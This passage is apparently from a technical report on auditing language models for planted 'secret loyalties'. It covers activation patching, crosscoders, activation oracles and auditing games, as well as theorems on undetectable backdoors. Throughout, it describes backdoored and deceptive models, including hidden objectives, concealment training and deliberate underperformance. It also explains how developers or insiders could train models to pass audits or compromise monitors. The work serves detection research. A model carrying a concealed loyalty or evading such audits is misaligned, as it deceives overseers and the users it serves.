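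The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company under suspicion and doesn't rule out deliberate training. An auditor with access to Grok 4 could test the explanation by telling the model that another company had built it. If xAI is right, the model should often search for the views of that company's owner. If it kept searching for Musk's, the auditor would have to look for another cause. Searching the training data for examples that rewarded consulting Musk's views would be more direct, but outsiders couldn't do that. In *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) notes that xAI hadn't even published a system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's training and safety tests.

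### Restoring the reference's activations at the name

If no innocent reason accounts for the change, the auditor can test whether the change inside the model causes the favouring by using activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations during a run and measures the effect on its output. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" makes it answer "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer.

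An auditor would keep the text the same and copy activations between the two models instead. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced this as cross-model activation patching, to find out why fine-tuned models had become better at keeping track of objects in a text. For a flagged company, the procedure is:

1. Run the reference on a decision prompt and save its activations at the tokens of the company's name, at every layer.
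2. Run the suspect on the same prompt, but replace its activations at those tokens with the saved ones.
3. Compare the log-odds of the option that helps the company with and without the replacement.
4. Repeat with the names of the matched companies.

Replacing every layer is important because, if the auditor changes only a middle layer, information from the suspect's own version of the name has already reached later tokens in the layers below it.

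In the earlier invented example, the candidate's log-odds rose by 0.45 and those of its matches by an average of 0.30. The results of the interventions might look like this:

| Change made to the suspect | Candidate | Average match | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Reference's activations at the name | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Reference's value along the flagged direction | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
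| Reference's value along a random direction | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Restoring the name removes four-fifths of the excess favouring and hardly affects the matches, so the favouring depends mostly on how the suspect processes this name. It could still come from new facts, because a model may store those at the name too. The auditor should repeat the test on prompts that supply the facts.

The suspect model may also keep favouring the entity when the auditor replaces only the model's activations at the entity's name with those from the trusted checkpoint. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested where the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version arose when both read the same text. In OLMo 2, post-training had lowered a score from −0.12 to −0.50. Replacing the fine-tuned model's activations at the text's tokens with the base model's, in any one of the 12 layers tested, left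 the score between −0.61 and −0.44. The same replacement at the tokens after the text, in layer 14, raised the score to −0.02. Post-training had apparently changed what the model did after reading the text.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, obtained a similar result for planted behaviours. They tested 12 narrow fine-tunes of each of three models with up to 8 billion parameters. They replaced each fine-tuned model's keys and values, the stored information that later tokens use from earlier ones, with the base model's. Most trained habits and dispositions largely disappeared, including a tendency to give harmful answers, but trained skills, such as extracting records from text, mostly survived.

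The most influential positions were in the system prompt and the chat markers, and for dispositions the last token of the prompt mattered a lot. These tokens were the same in every training example, so an implant trained on conversations that all mention one company might also depend on the tokens of its name, but Loos and Eberle didn't test this. An auditor should therefore restore the name first, then the tokens after it, and finally the whole prompt. Fully fine-tuned models seemed to rely less on the stored information than models with low-rank adapters, so the test may remove less of an implant in a commercial model.

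Patching can also create effects that neither model has. In *Represented but misread*, the fine-tuned version of a second model, Apertus, scored −0.04, but when the base model received some of the fine-tuned model's activations, its score fell to −0.48. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) lists several known causes of misleading results: the replacement may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself or open a normally inactive pathway, or the experimenter may have chosen a poor measure. Patching between the reference and a clean control fine-tune would show how large such effects are when there is no implant.

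### Removing and adding the flagged direction

If the audit also produced a direction, such as a dictionary latent or an average activation difference around the company's name, the auditor can test it separately by first setting the suspect's activations along this direction back to the reference's values, as in the overfitting test by Minder and colleagues. If the suspect stops favouring the company, the favouring depended on the direction. The auditor then adds the direction to the reference's activations. If the reference starts to favour the company, the direction is enough to produce the effect.

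According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), evidence for a mechanism is strong when patching restores the behaviour, removal destroys it, and the effect carries over to new examples. New examples matter particularly here because the auditor picked the direction for its unusual values on the old prompts.

If adding a steering direction makes a model talk about a company, that doesn't show the model is loyal to it. The direction may only represent the company, in which case adding it makes the company's name more likely in any sentence, including a critical one. A clean model has such a direction for every well-known company.

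The choice of answer options can separate the two effects. Suppose steering adds $a$ to the log-probability of any answer that names the company and $b$ to any answer that helps it. If the model must choose between awarding the company a contract and reopening the bidding, only the first option names the company, so the log-odds of awarding the contract rise by $a + b$. If the choice is between renewing the company's contract and cancelling it, both options name the company, so $a$ cancels and the log-odds of renewal rise by only $b$. With $a = 1.2$ and $b = 0$, the log-odds would rise by 1.2 on the first question, which would look like strong favouritism, but would not change on the second.

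This test also needs the matched names. If removing the direction lowers the candidate's shift from 0.45 to 0.20 and the matched names' shift from 0.30 to 0.05, the candidate's excess over the matched names is still 0.15. The direction then represents goodwill towards companies in general, and something else in the model distinguishes the candidate.

### Testing behaviour with the suspected principal

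After these tests, the auditor knows which entity to ask about and can use Lamerton and Roger's principal-swap check. The conversations in that check should vary how much the principal stands to gain, to help distinguish liking the principal from acting on its behalf.

It also matters whether the model discloses the favouring, since a secret loyalty is by definition undisclosed. Betley and colleagues use prompts in which the company's identity shouldn't affect the answer, and estimate the share of answers that it changed:

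$$p_{\text{biased}} = \frac{p_{\text{named}} - p_{\text{baseline}}}{1 - p_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{named}}$ is how often the answer favours the company when the prompt names it, and $p_{\text{baseline}}$ is how often it does when the prompt doesn't. If these are 65% and 50%, the name changed about 30 answers in every 100. Suppose 10 of the 65 favourable answers disclose the influence and 12 more mention a possible conflict of interest. Even if all 22 are among the changed answers, at least 8 changed answers contain neither warning.

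### How likely a flagged model is to have an implant

Nobody knows how many models have an implant, so the figures here are invented. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has one, and an audit detects 80% of implants but also flags 5% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, 100 have an implant and the audit flags 80 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 80 of the 5,075 flagged models, or about 1.6%, have an implant.

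A second test with the same error rates helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first test's. That means a clean model that fails one test is no more likely than other clean models to fail the other, and likewise for models with an implant. Each failed test then multiplies the odds of an implant by 0.80/0.05, or 16:

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ failed tests} = \frac{1}{999} \times 16^n.$$

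| Independent tests failed | Implanted models | Clean models | Share with an implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 64 | 250 | 20% |
| 3 | 51 | 12 | 80% |

Requiring more failures also misses more implants. Of the original 100, only 51 fail all three tests.

The two tests are unlikely to be independent. If a company's successful product has changed the suspect's activations, it has probably changed the suspect's recommendations too, and both tests will flag the company. Suppose a clean model that fails the first test has a 50% chance of failing the second. About 2,498 clean models then fail both, and only 2.5% of all the models that fail both have an implant, barely more than after one test.

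Patching and steering can both show that a change affects behaviour, which rules out many flukes. But neither can show whether the change was planted, because an innocent change can affect behaviour just as much. A search of the training data would be a better second test because it fails for different reasons.

The starting probability also matters. If a credible tip from an employee raised it to 1 in 20 before the audit, a single failed test would raise the probability to about 46%.

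### What the auditor can report

The weakest finding is an unexplained change. The suspect's activations or probabilities around one name have shifted more than in the controls, and the auditor has checked for innocent explanations and found none that fits. This justifies further investigation, but the change may have no practical effect.

A behavioural effect is a stronger finding. It means the auditor has shown that the suspect makes choices that help the entity but doesn't do the same for similar entities, and preferably that restoring the reference's activations stops this. This can be reason enough to delay a release or retrain the model, whatever the cause. Grok 4 fits this category on the public evidence, although nobody outside xAI has published the internal tests. The favouring of Anthropic that Betley and colleagues measured also fits, though they add that inferences about a model's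 values from its behaviour can be wrong, and that a model may support its maker in some contexts and not in others.

To call the effect a secret loyalty, the auditor also needs evidence of intent. This has to come from outside the model, because the same weights could result from an accident or a deliberate act. The auditor needs the training data and its sources, the code and reward definitions for each stage, and logs showing who changed them and who approved the changes. If an employee added a batch of conversations that rewarded favouring one company, and gave it a misleading description, that would be strong evidence of intent. If the same batch was labelled something like "partner content" and approved by three people, that would suggest a commercial decision, though it could still be a secret one if the developer never told its users.

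Records may also show that harmful documents came from a public website without showing who wrote them, or a capable insider may have altered the logs. If the developer has no records or won't share them, the auditor should report that too, but neither makes a behavioural effect evidence of intent.

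## Auditing when no trusted reference exists

Every checkpoint comparison needs an earlier version of the suspect model that the auditor can trust. An auditor may lack one for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

Sometimes the developer has released only the finished model. A clean earlier version may still be on the developer's servers, so the auditor should ask for it before trying anything else.

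In other cases an earlier checkpoint is available, but the suspected person or company controlled it. If the checkpoint already contains the loyalty, the comparison will miss it. Someone who can edit the checkpoint could also make it less favourable to an innocent company, so that later training seems to have favoured that company. The comparison is therefore weak evidence, whether or not it flags anyone.

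The loyalty may also predate every checkpoint, for example because somebody poisoned the pretraining data. Comparing models from the same family then won't reveal it, because they all share it. The auditor needs either a model trained on different data or a method that doesn't compare checkpoints.

### Comparing the suspect with another developer's model

Auditors can instead compare the suspect model with one from another developer, since an insider at one company is unlikely to have tampered with another company's model too. A crosscoder has separate weights for each model, so it can compare them even though their activations have no common coordinates. But ordinary crosscoders tend to learn patterns that both models share, so they may miss a loyalty that only the suspect has.

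The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), from Jiralerspong and Bricken's *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divides the dictionary into three parts before training. The latents in $I_A$ belong to model A, those in $I_B$ belong to model B, and those in $I_S$ are shared. Leaving out constant terms, the reconstructions are

$$\hat h^A = \sum_{j \in I_A \cup I_S} f_j\, d_j^A, \qquad \hat h^B = \sum_{j \in I_B \cup I_S} f_j\, d_j^B.$$

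A latent in $I_A$ isn't used to reconstruct model B, so training doesn't push it to become shared. The main dictionaries had 131,072 latents, with 5% reserved for each model. Collecting the activations took about a day on three H100 processors, and training took another day on one.

The crosscoder needs both models' activations for the same text, but the models may split that text into different tokens. One may treat "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9". The alignment procedure goes through both sequences from left to right and pairs the activations of tokens that spell the same text. When two tokens don't match, it adds tokens to whichever side has less text until the two sides match, then pairs the activations at the last token of each. This worked on 992 of 1,000 texts for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Using the last token suits an entity audit because a model can usually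 identify a person only after processing the whole name.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also wanted to check, without relying on the crosscoder, whether a latent really belongs to one model. They trained a linear map that translates one model's activations into the other's as well as possible. They then steered the first model with the latent's vector and the second with its translation, using open prompts such as "What's on your mind?". A language model rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is

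$$\text{exclusivity} = 6 - \text{similarity}.$$

A score of 5 means the two models changed in completely different ways. The DFC's exclusive latents scored 5 more often than the most one-sided latents from a standard crosscoder. However, a latent can also score 5 because the map translated it badly.

### Political latents in Qwen and Llama

The main comparison was between Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta. One of the latents exclusive to Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. When this latent was suppressed, it described the use of the military and the civilian deaths, and when the latent was amplified, it defended the government.

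Llama had an exclusive latent for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it produced assertions that the United States was superior to other countries. Suppressing it had no clear effect, so there is no sign that Llama's ordinary answers depend on it.

In tests with 30 prompts per latent, steering had almost no effect on the other model. Each latent also seems specific to one country. When Jiralerspong and Bricken steered with the latents on questions about other countries, the models still brought up the Chinese Communist Party or American greatness.

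The Communist Party latent appeared in all five DFCs, which were trained with different random seeds or partition sizes, and the American exceptionalism latent appeared in four. Narrower latents appeared less reliably. The Taiwan and Hong Kong latents each appeared in two of the three runs with the largest partitions and in neither of the other two. A loyalty to a single official would probably be narrower still, so an auditor should train several DFCs before concluding that the model has no hidden loyalty.

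A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, again found a Communist Party latent in the Chinese model. This isn't an independent confirmation, because DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B. The same comparison found a latent that controls GPT-OSS-20B's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political latents but not the copyright latent, which is therefore better evidence that the method can find something nobody suspected.

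### More real differences and more false ones

Nobody has a full list of the differences between two real models, so Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested the DFC on artificial data. They created 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two simulated models. The DFC recovered more of these 102 than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably also true of real models. But it usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it assigned to one model. This is probably because the DFC reserves a fixed number of latents for each model, and if there are too few real differences, something else fills them.

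They think this trade-off is worthwhile in a safety audit, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. Whether it is depends on how many harmless differences there are to check. Of about 6,550 latents reserved for each model, 5,129 in Qwen and 4,133 in Llama were active and interpretable. A language model flagged 251 of the Qwen latents and 351 of the Llama latents as potentially important, but most concerned subjects such as violence, sex or hacking, and many had a near-duplicate on the other model's list. Some unimportant latents, such as Llama's for hiking trails and Qwen's for leap years, still got a perfect exclusivity score of 5.

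The filter screened for signs of harm, such as prejudice, deception or dangerous advice. A latent representing one supplier's merits might not have seemed harmful, so a loyalty auditor would also need to search the descriptions for people or organizations the model might be loyal to.

### Why a difference between developers is not evidence of an implant

Models from two developers will differ in how they treat most politicians, companies and states even if nobody has tampered with either, because the developers use different data, languages and content policies and operate under different laws. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the DFC work, notes that the method doesn't determine where a latent came from. The developer may have trained the behaviour deliberately, or the model may have picked it up from its data. The finding also shows only a difference in how the models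 represent an idea, since Llama can describe the Communist Party's positions although it has no single direction like Qwen's.

Without a common starting point, it is also harder to distinguish a hidden loyalty from ordinary variation between models. Suppose a suspect model favours one company over similar ones by 0.45 log-odds more than the reference does. That difference is nine standard deviations if control fine-tunes vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, but only about 1.1 if the comparison is with models from different developers and their standard deviation is 0.40. Both standard deviations are invented, but Chang and colleagues found that even models with the same training recipe were much less alike when their pretraining seeds differed.

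Comparing the suspect with ten models from different developers is better than comparing it with one. If only the suspect favours a certain minister, the auditor has a reason to investigate, though a policy specific to its developer could also explain the difference. Agreement among the models doesn't rule out a hidden loyalty, because the same poisoned web pages could have been in all of their training data.

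An independent model can also supply a measuring tool. The entity comparison needs a direction that represents favour, which the auditor could calculate in another developer's model and translate. Jiralerspong and Bricken did this with a direction for sycophancy. They took the ten shared latents whose Llama vectors were most similar to it and averaged the corresponding Qwen vectors:

$$v^B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \cos(d_i^A, v^A).$$

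Steering Qwen with the result made it flatter users much as Llama had. Nobody appears to have tried this with a direction for favouring an entity.

### Using the suspect as its own control

An auditor can also do without a second model and compare how the suspect treats similar entities. Using the log-odds $y$ and the matched entities $M_c$ from the earlier entity comparison, the gap for candidate $c$ is

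$$L_c = y_c - \frac{1}{|M_c|}\sum_{m \in M_c} y_m.$$

The before-and-after comparison measures $E_c = L_c^S - L_c^R$, the suspect's gap minus the reference's gap. Without a reference, the auditor can measure only $L_c^S$.

Suppose the suspect's gap for a company is 0.60. If a clean earlier version would have had a gap of 0.55, training added almost nothing, and the company has a good reputation. If the earlier gap would have been zero, training added all of it. Without the earlier version, the auditor can't distinguish these cases or tell at which stage the favouritism appeared. However, a loyalty from pretraining still contributes to $L_c^S$, whereas it would cancel out of $E_c$.

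The missing baseline matters least in decisions where a neutral model should treat everyone the same. Lamerton and Roger's principal-swap check relies on the fact that a safe model should refuse to encourage violence on behalf of any politician, so the expected gap between politicians is about zero. Recommending a supplier is a poor test because some suppliers are better than others. An auditor could instead ask the model to score job applications that are identical except for the former employer, or to decide whether to report the same accounting error at different companies.

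For other decisions, models from several other developers can provide a rough baseline. If their gaps for the company range from 0.50 to 0.65, the suspect's 0.60 is ordinary. This comparison needs only output probabilities, so the auditor doesn't have to align the models' activations.

### Making a reference out of the suspect

The auditor can also try to make the suspect behave more like its clean earlier version, most easily by changing its prompt. Adversarial decoding, for example, can use a model with a safety prompt as a substitute reference. A loyalty auditor could tell the suspect that another company built it, or that it must be strictly impartial, and compare its decisions with the ones it usually makes.

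This works only if the new prompt turns the loyalty off. Favouritism that depends on the model's identity may well disappear, as it did when Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was a different model. But if a loyalty is active under both prompts, it cancels out of the comparison, as it would with a poisoned checkpoint.

A contrast within one model can also mislead the auditor. *AuditBench* gave its investigating agent two kinds of steering vector, one calculated by contrasting honest answers with dishonest ones, and the other by contrasting openings that invite a confession with ordinary openings. The honesty vector reduced the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Models steered with it often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. The confession vector did better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 planted behaviours.

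Another option is to train the suspect further on clean data and use the result as the reference. Suppose the loyalty shifts some score by $u$, and the extra training leaves a fraction $\rho$ of that shift in place. If the extra training also changes the score by $o$ for ordinary reasons, the suspect minus the new reference is

$$(1-\rho)\,u - o.$$

With $u = 0.45$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the loyalty contributes only 0.045 to the difference, which is less than one standard deviation in the example above. The auditor can't measure $\rho$ without first finding the loyalty.

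There is some reason to expect $\rho$ to be high. Lamerton and Roger report that Hubinger and colleagues showed that backdoors can persist through safety training, and that training against the bad behaviour can hide a backdoor instead of removing it. Zhang and colleagues planted product preferences during pretraining, and these also survived two stages of clean post-training.

An auditor can test the procedure by planting a known loyalty in a copy of the suspect, applying the same extra training and measuring how much of the loyalty remains. If most of it remains, this kind of reference is useless. If the test loyalty disappears, one planted by an attacker may still be harder to remove, especially if the attacker planted it early or trained it to resist removal.

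### Searching a single model for a hidden objective

Methods that examine only the suspect model can in principle find a loyalty no matter when the model acquired it, because they don't rely on a comparison with an earlier checkpoint that might share it. Researchers have tested them in auditing games, in which one team trains a model with a hidden objective and other teams try to find out what it is.

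In the best-known auditing game, which Marks and colleagues described in 2025, the model exploited flaws in how its answers were scored and had been trained to conceal this. *AuditBench* reports that three of the four teams, which had different levels of access to the model, identified this hidden objective. Lamerton and Roger add that methods based on sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, while direct questions never did under realistic conditions.

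This is encouraging, but four teams are a small sample, and the objective wasn't tied to a particular person or organization. The same people also can't repeat the game once they know the answer. In another game, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Automated auditors allow many more trials, but their results are less encouraging. In *AuditBench*, five tools that use a model's internals raised an auditing agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on synthetic documents with supervised concealment training. The tools made little difference on the corresponding transcript-trained models and reduced success when the concealment training used KTO. The benefit varied widely by behaviour. For a document-trained model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder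 and 14 with an activation oracle.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied models that had learned a secret and denied knowing it. One gave advice suited to a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. To find the relevant latents without a reference model, they ranked each latent $f$ by

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar a_f \,\log\frac{1}{d_f},$$

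where $\bar a_f$ is its average activity on the chosen tokens and $d_f$ measures how often it is active in general. For two equally active latents, one that is usually active on 1 token in 10,000 scores four times as high as one active on 1 in 10. This discounts common concepts, which is part of what subtracting a reference would do, but a latent for an obscure company would score highly in a clean model too.

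The ranking and the logit lens both helped another model guess the secret, but writing the beginning of the audited model's answer for it worked better than either. The guessing model was also told what kind of secret to look for, which a loyalty auditor often won't know.

### Activation oracles with and without a reference

Some of the experiments described earlier used activation oracles to interpret differences between two models, but an oracle can also describe a single model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made one by fine-tuning a copy of a language model on about a million examples. It learned to use activations to answer questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and predict the words before or after a passage.

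To use it, the auditor writes a question with some placeholder tokens and adds the suspect's activations $v_i$ to the oracle's own activations $h_i$ at those tokens:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

The rescaling lets the same oracle accept ordinary activations or activation differences. It also discards their length, so the auditor can't use the oracle to find out whether training changed the model slightly or a lot.

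| Test | Reference used? | Oracle | Best earlier white-box method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a secret word | No | 21% correct | 4% correct |
| Identifying a hidden instruction | No | 59% correct | 52% correct |
| Describing training on harmful advice | Yes, through activation differences | About 2 out of 5 | About 2 out of 5 |

The oracle can therefore find some hidden information without a reference. The table doesn't show how much a reference would help, because the tests used different models and questions. In the third test, a grade of 2 meant identifying the subject of the training, such as risky financial advice.

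A further test, by Karvonen and colleagues, is closer to an entity audit. They trained models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave each model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle had to use the activations on that sentence to state facts such as the person's favourite food. It was right about 14% of the time on the open models, compared with 5% for an untrained oracle. The fine-tuned models themselves answered correctly over 80% of the time when asked directly. The oracle can therefore recover some of what training attached to a name, but it misses most of it.

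The oracles in these tests relied partly on a reference, because Karvonen and colleagues trained them on the original model's activations before using them on fine-tuned versions. An auditor without a trusted earlier checkpoint would have to train the oracle on the suspect model. This takes only about 10 H100-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters, but the oracle would start as a copy of the suspect and might inherit its loyalty. Nobody appears to have tested whether such an oracle would reveal that loyalty.

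Oracles often give wrong answers and do not flag uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another problem, text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and bases its answer on that text. If the text praises a company, the oracle may report that the model favours the company when it has only recovered the praise. The auditor should therefore use neutral text, ask the same question about matched names, and repeat the test on models from other developers.

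Success on test models may also depend on how researchers trained them. In *How to train your model organism*, the Jacobian lens revealed less of a planted gender bias in medical models that had kept more of the original model's chat quality (rank correlation −0.40). The same paper found the opposite for the logit lens on the OLMo organisms, so a more natural model isn't reliably easier or harder to read.

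The options differ in what the auditor has to assume:

| Option | What it assumes | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another developer's model | The suspected party didn't influence both models | Broad differences, such as political leanings, including those from pretraining | Their origin, many narrow loyalties, and any loyalty both models share |
| Matched entities within the suspect | A neutral model would treat these entities alike | Unequal treatment, whenever it began | Whether training added it, and loyalties that the prompts don't activate |
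| The suspect with a different prompt | The prompt switches the loyalty off | Favouritism tied to an identity or instruction | Loyalties active under both prompts |
| The suspect after further training | The training removes most of the loyalty | Implants that clean data can weaken | Implants that survive the training |
| Tools that examine only the suspect | The loyalty affects the activations on the chosen texts | Some hidden words, instructions and objectives | Whether a finding is unusual, unless other models get the same test |

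## What the comparison can prove when the developer knows the test

Most experiments so far have used models that were not trained to defeat the method used to examine them. A developer who knows how the auditor will compare checkpoints can train the suspect model with that comparison in mind. How much this helps the developer depends on whether the auditor wants to show that the weights changed or to work out what the change means.

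### A visible change with an obscure meaning

An auditor who has both sets of weights can subtract one from the other to show that they changed. Even one changed weight out of 70 billion produces a nonzero difference and a different file hash. No training method can prevent this, because training affects a model's behaviour only by changing its weights.

An exact comparison is useful when nothing should have changed, for example to check that customers are getting the same model the auditor tested. But ordinary training has also changed most of the weights between a reference checkpoint and a suspect model, so a change alone is not evidence of loyalty. The comparison also can't detect tampering outside the model. *Secretly loyal AIs threat vectors and mitigation strategies* points out that an attacker could target a model's document search or surrounding tools, which may receive less oversight.

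To find out what a change means, the auditor has to reduce billions of differences to something a person can read, such as a list of tokens or a score for each company:

$$s = f(\theta_S, \theta_R).$$

The weight difference is zero only when the two models have identical weights, but a huge number of different models give the same score $s$. Some of them may be loyal to somebody and still score within the normal range. A developer who knows $f$ could train the suspect to be one of these. The weights would still contain the change, but this method would no longer reveal what it does.

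*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes a different kind of audit, which compares a model with its base to check whether someone has removed its refusals. After the experimenters optimised a small Qwen model against this audit, both of the audit's signals looked harmless, although the model answered all 20 held-out harmful prompts unsafely. The weight signal stayed high in six ordinary fine-tunes that also made models less restricted, so evading it seems to take deliberate effort.

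Other methods may be easier to evade. In the experiments described earlier, mixing in unrelated data and training on another model's answers both made planted behaviours harder to read. Lamerton and Roger also call it an open question whether the linear probes that detected sleeper agents would work on deceptive models with adversarial training.

### What each adversary controls

| Adversary | Controls | Does not control |
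|---|---|---|
| Outside poisoner | Some documents that may enter the training data | The rest of the training, the checkpoints and the audit |
| Insider at one stage | The data, code or rewards of that stage | Earlier checkpoints, later training and the audit |
| Leadership | Training, the choice of reference and the auditor's access | Only what outsiders already hold or can check for themselves |

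An outside poisoner can study published audits and practise on open models, but can't test the attack on the target model before its release. *Secretly loyal AIs threat vectors and mitigation strategies* suggests that someone with so little visibility could probably instil only basic backdoors during pretraining.

An insider who can run the audit on a finished stage can keep adjusting the training until the model passes. The auditor may still have a clean checkpoint from before that stage, and later training might undo the insider's work, but the insider's access may not be limited to one stage. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers acknowledge that they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service.

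An audit is hardest to protect from the developer's own leaders. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that senior executives and technical leads have direct access to training infrastructure and can bypass security and monitoring. They could give the auditor a poisoned reference, or a clean model in place of the one they deploy. They could also tamper with the auditor's tools. According to Forethought's research agenda, someone with access to the training pipeline could compromise the model that monitors the suspect. They could compromise a language model that grades audit results in the same way.

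Choosing the wrong reference by mistake may do little harm. When *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* compared an edited chat model with the pretrained base instead of the correct chat version, the weight signal fell only from 1.0 to 0.77, and the audit still detected the edit. Choosing the wrong reference dishonestly is much worse, so the paper recommends that the publisher sign the reference's hash or that hardware attest where the model came from. A publisher's signature is useful against somebody who altered the model after publication, but not when the publisher's own leadership is under suspicion.

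### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Even an auditor with unlimited access may face a theoretical limit on what they can detect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the model's decision on any application by slightly altering the application.

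Let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ satisfies

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(h)=1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\bigr| \le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the security parameter $n$, roughly the length of the key. The right-hand side shrinks faster than one over any power of $n$, so for a long key an efficient test does almost no better than guessing.

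Goldwasser and colleagues prove that two kinds of backdoor can evade detection. The first can be added to any classifier. It checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, which only someone with the key can produce, and if so takes control of the output. Like most cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An auditor can query both the original and the backdoored model without ever finding an input on which they differ. But the construction doesn't hide the signature check from someone who inspects the weights.

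The second backdoor is undetectable even to an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. One version of the proof assumes that certain lattice problems, which also underlie much of post-quantum cryptography, are hard to solve.

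The constructions show how far these results cover an auditor with more evidence:

| What the auditor has | Signature backdoor | Random-number backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Only the outputs of a clean earlier version | The theorem applies | No checkpoint from the run is clean, because the tampering comes first |
| The weights of a clean earlier version | The theorem doesn't apply, and the added check is part of the visible change | As above |
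| A complete and honest training record | The theorem doesn't apply, because the agreed training wouldn't produce the check | The theorem applies unless the auditor supplied or verified the random numbers |

So the theorem doesn't rule out detection when the auditor has the weights of a clean checkpoint, but success isn't guaranteed, since the auditor still has to recognise the backdoor among all the other changes. A training record alone isn't enough, because repeating the training with the same tampered random numbers reproduces the same backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that they were drawn properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together.

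Large language models don't fit the second construction, because training normally changes all their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in the starting weights could survive such training. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models. But Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that this extension requires even models without a backdoor to contain obfuscated circuits, which are far from practical.

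Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor result covers deep networks and holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. It requires a random first layer that training doesn't change, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs within a fixed range. The backdoor lets its owner find very dissimilar inputs that give almost the same output, which is quite different from making a model favour a politician.

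The theorem also has little bearing on the broadest loyalties, where the model decides for itself when to help its principal. An undetectable backdoor can respond only to inputs that almost never occur in ordinary data, such as a password. A broadly loyal model would behave differently in some ordinary conversations, and an auditor could in principle find them. An outsider who poisons the training data probably can't rely on the theorem either, since Goldwasser and colleagues expect such attacks to be detectable under their definition.

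In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and Shafer (2024) prove that it's possible to remove a backdoor without finding it in classification tasks where the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple mathematical pattern. The proof doesn't cover requests for voting advice, because nobody has described the correct answers to those in this way.

### The auditor's replies and what they cost

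The auditor can keep the list of candidates, the prompts and the layers secret. Suppose an attacker has concealed a loyalty in 90% of the possible types of decision, and the auditor picks 20 types at random. The chance that the attacker has concealed the loyalty in all 20 is $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. Secrecy helps less if the concealment generalises to tests the attacker has never seen.

Keeping the list of candidates secret also makes the audit harder for others to check, and the list is no longer secret once the auditor has run it on the developer's servers. The auditor can publish a hash of the list beforehand and the list itself afterwards to prove that nobody chose the candidates after seeing the results. No published experiment seems to have measured how much secrecy helps in a loyalty audit.

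Using several unrelated methods forces the attacker to pass all of them at once. The methods should rely on different evidence, such as weights, answers and training data, because two methods that read the same activations may fail together. More tests also produce more false alarms. If five independent tests each flag 5% of clean models, about 23% of clean models will fail at least one.

Auditors should train the control models themselves. If the developer supplies them, it can choose unusually varied runs that make the suspect look normal. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) gives some idea of how many controls might be needed. It detects training on harmful answers by scoring a model's weight change against reference checkpoints. For a Llama model, the main accuracy measure rose only from 0.955 with one reference to 0.976 with 16, but the reported spread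 of the scores fell from 0.092 to 0.007. This suggests that a few references may be enough for a rough ranking, but that a stable score may need more. However, harmful training is a broader change than a loyalty to one person. The auditor would also still need the developer's starting checkpoint and recipe, and a lot of computing power.

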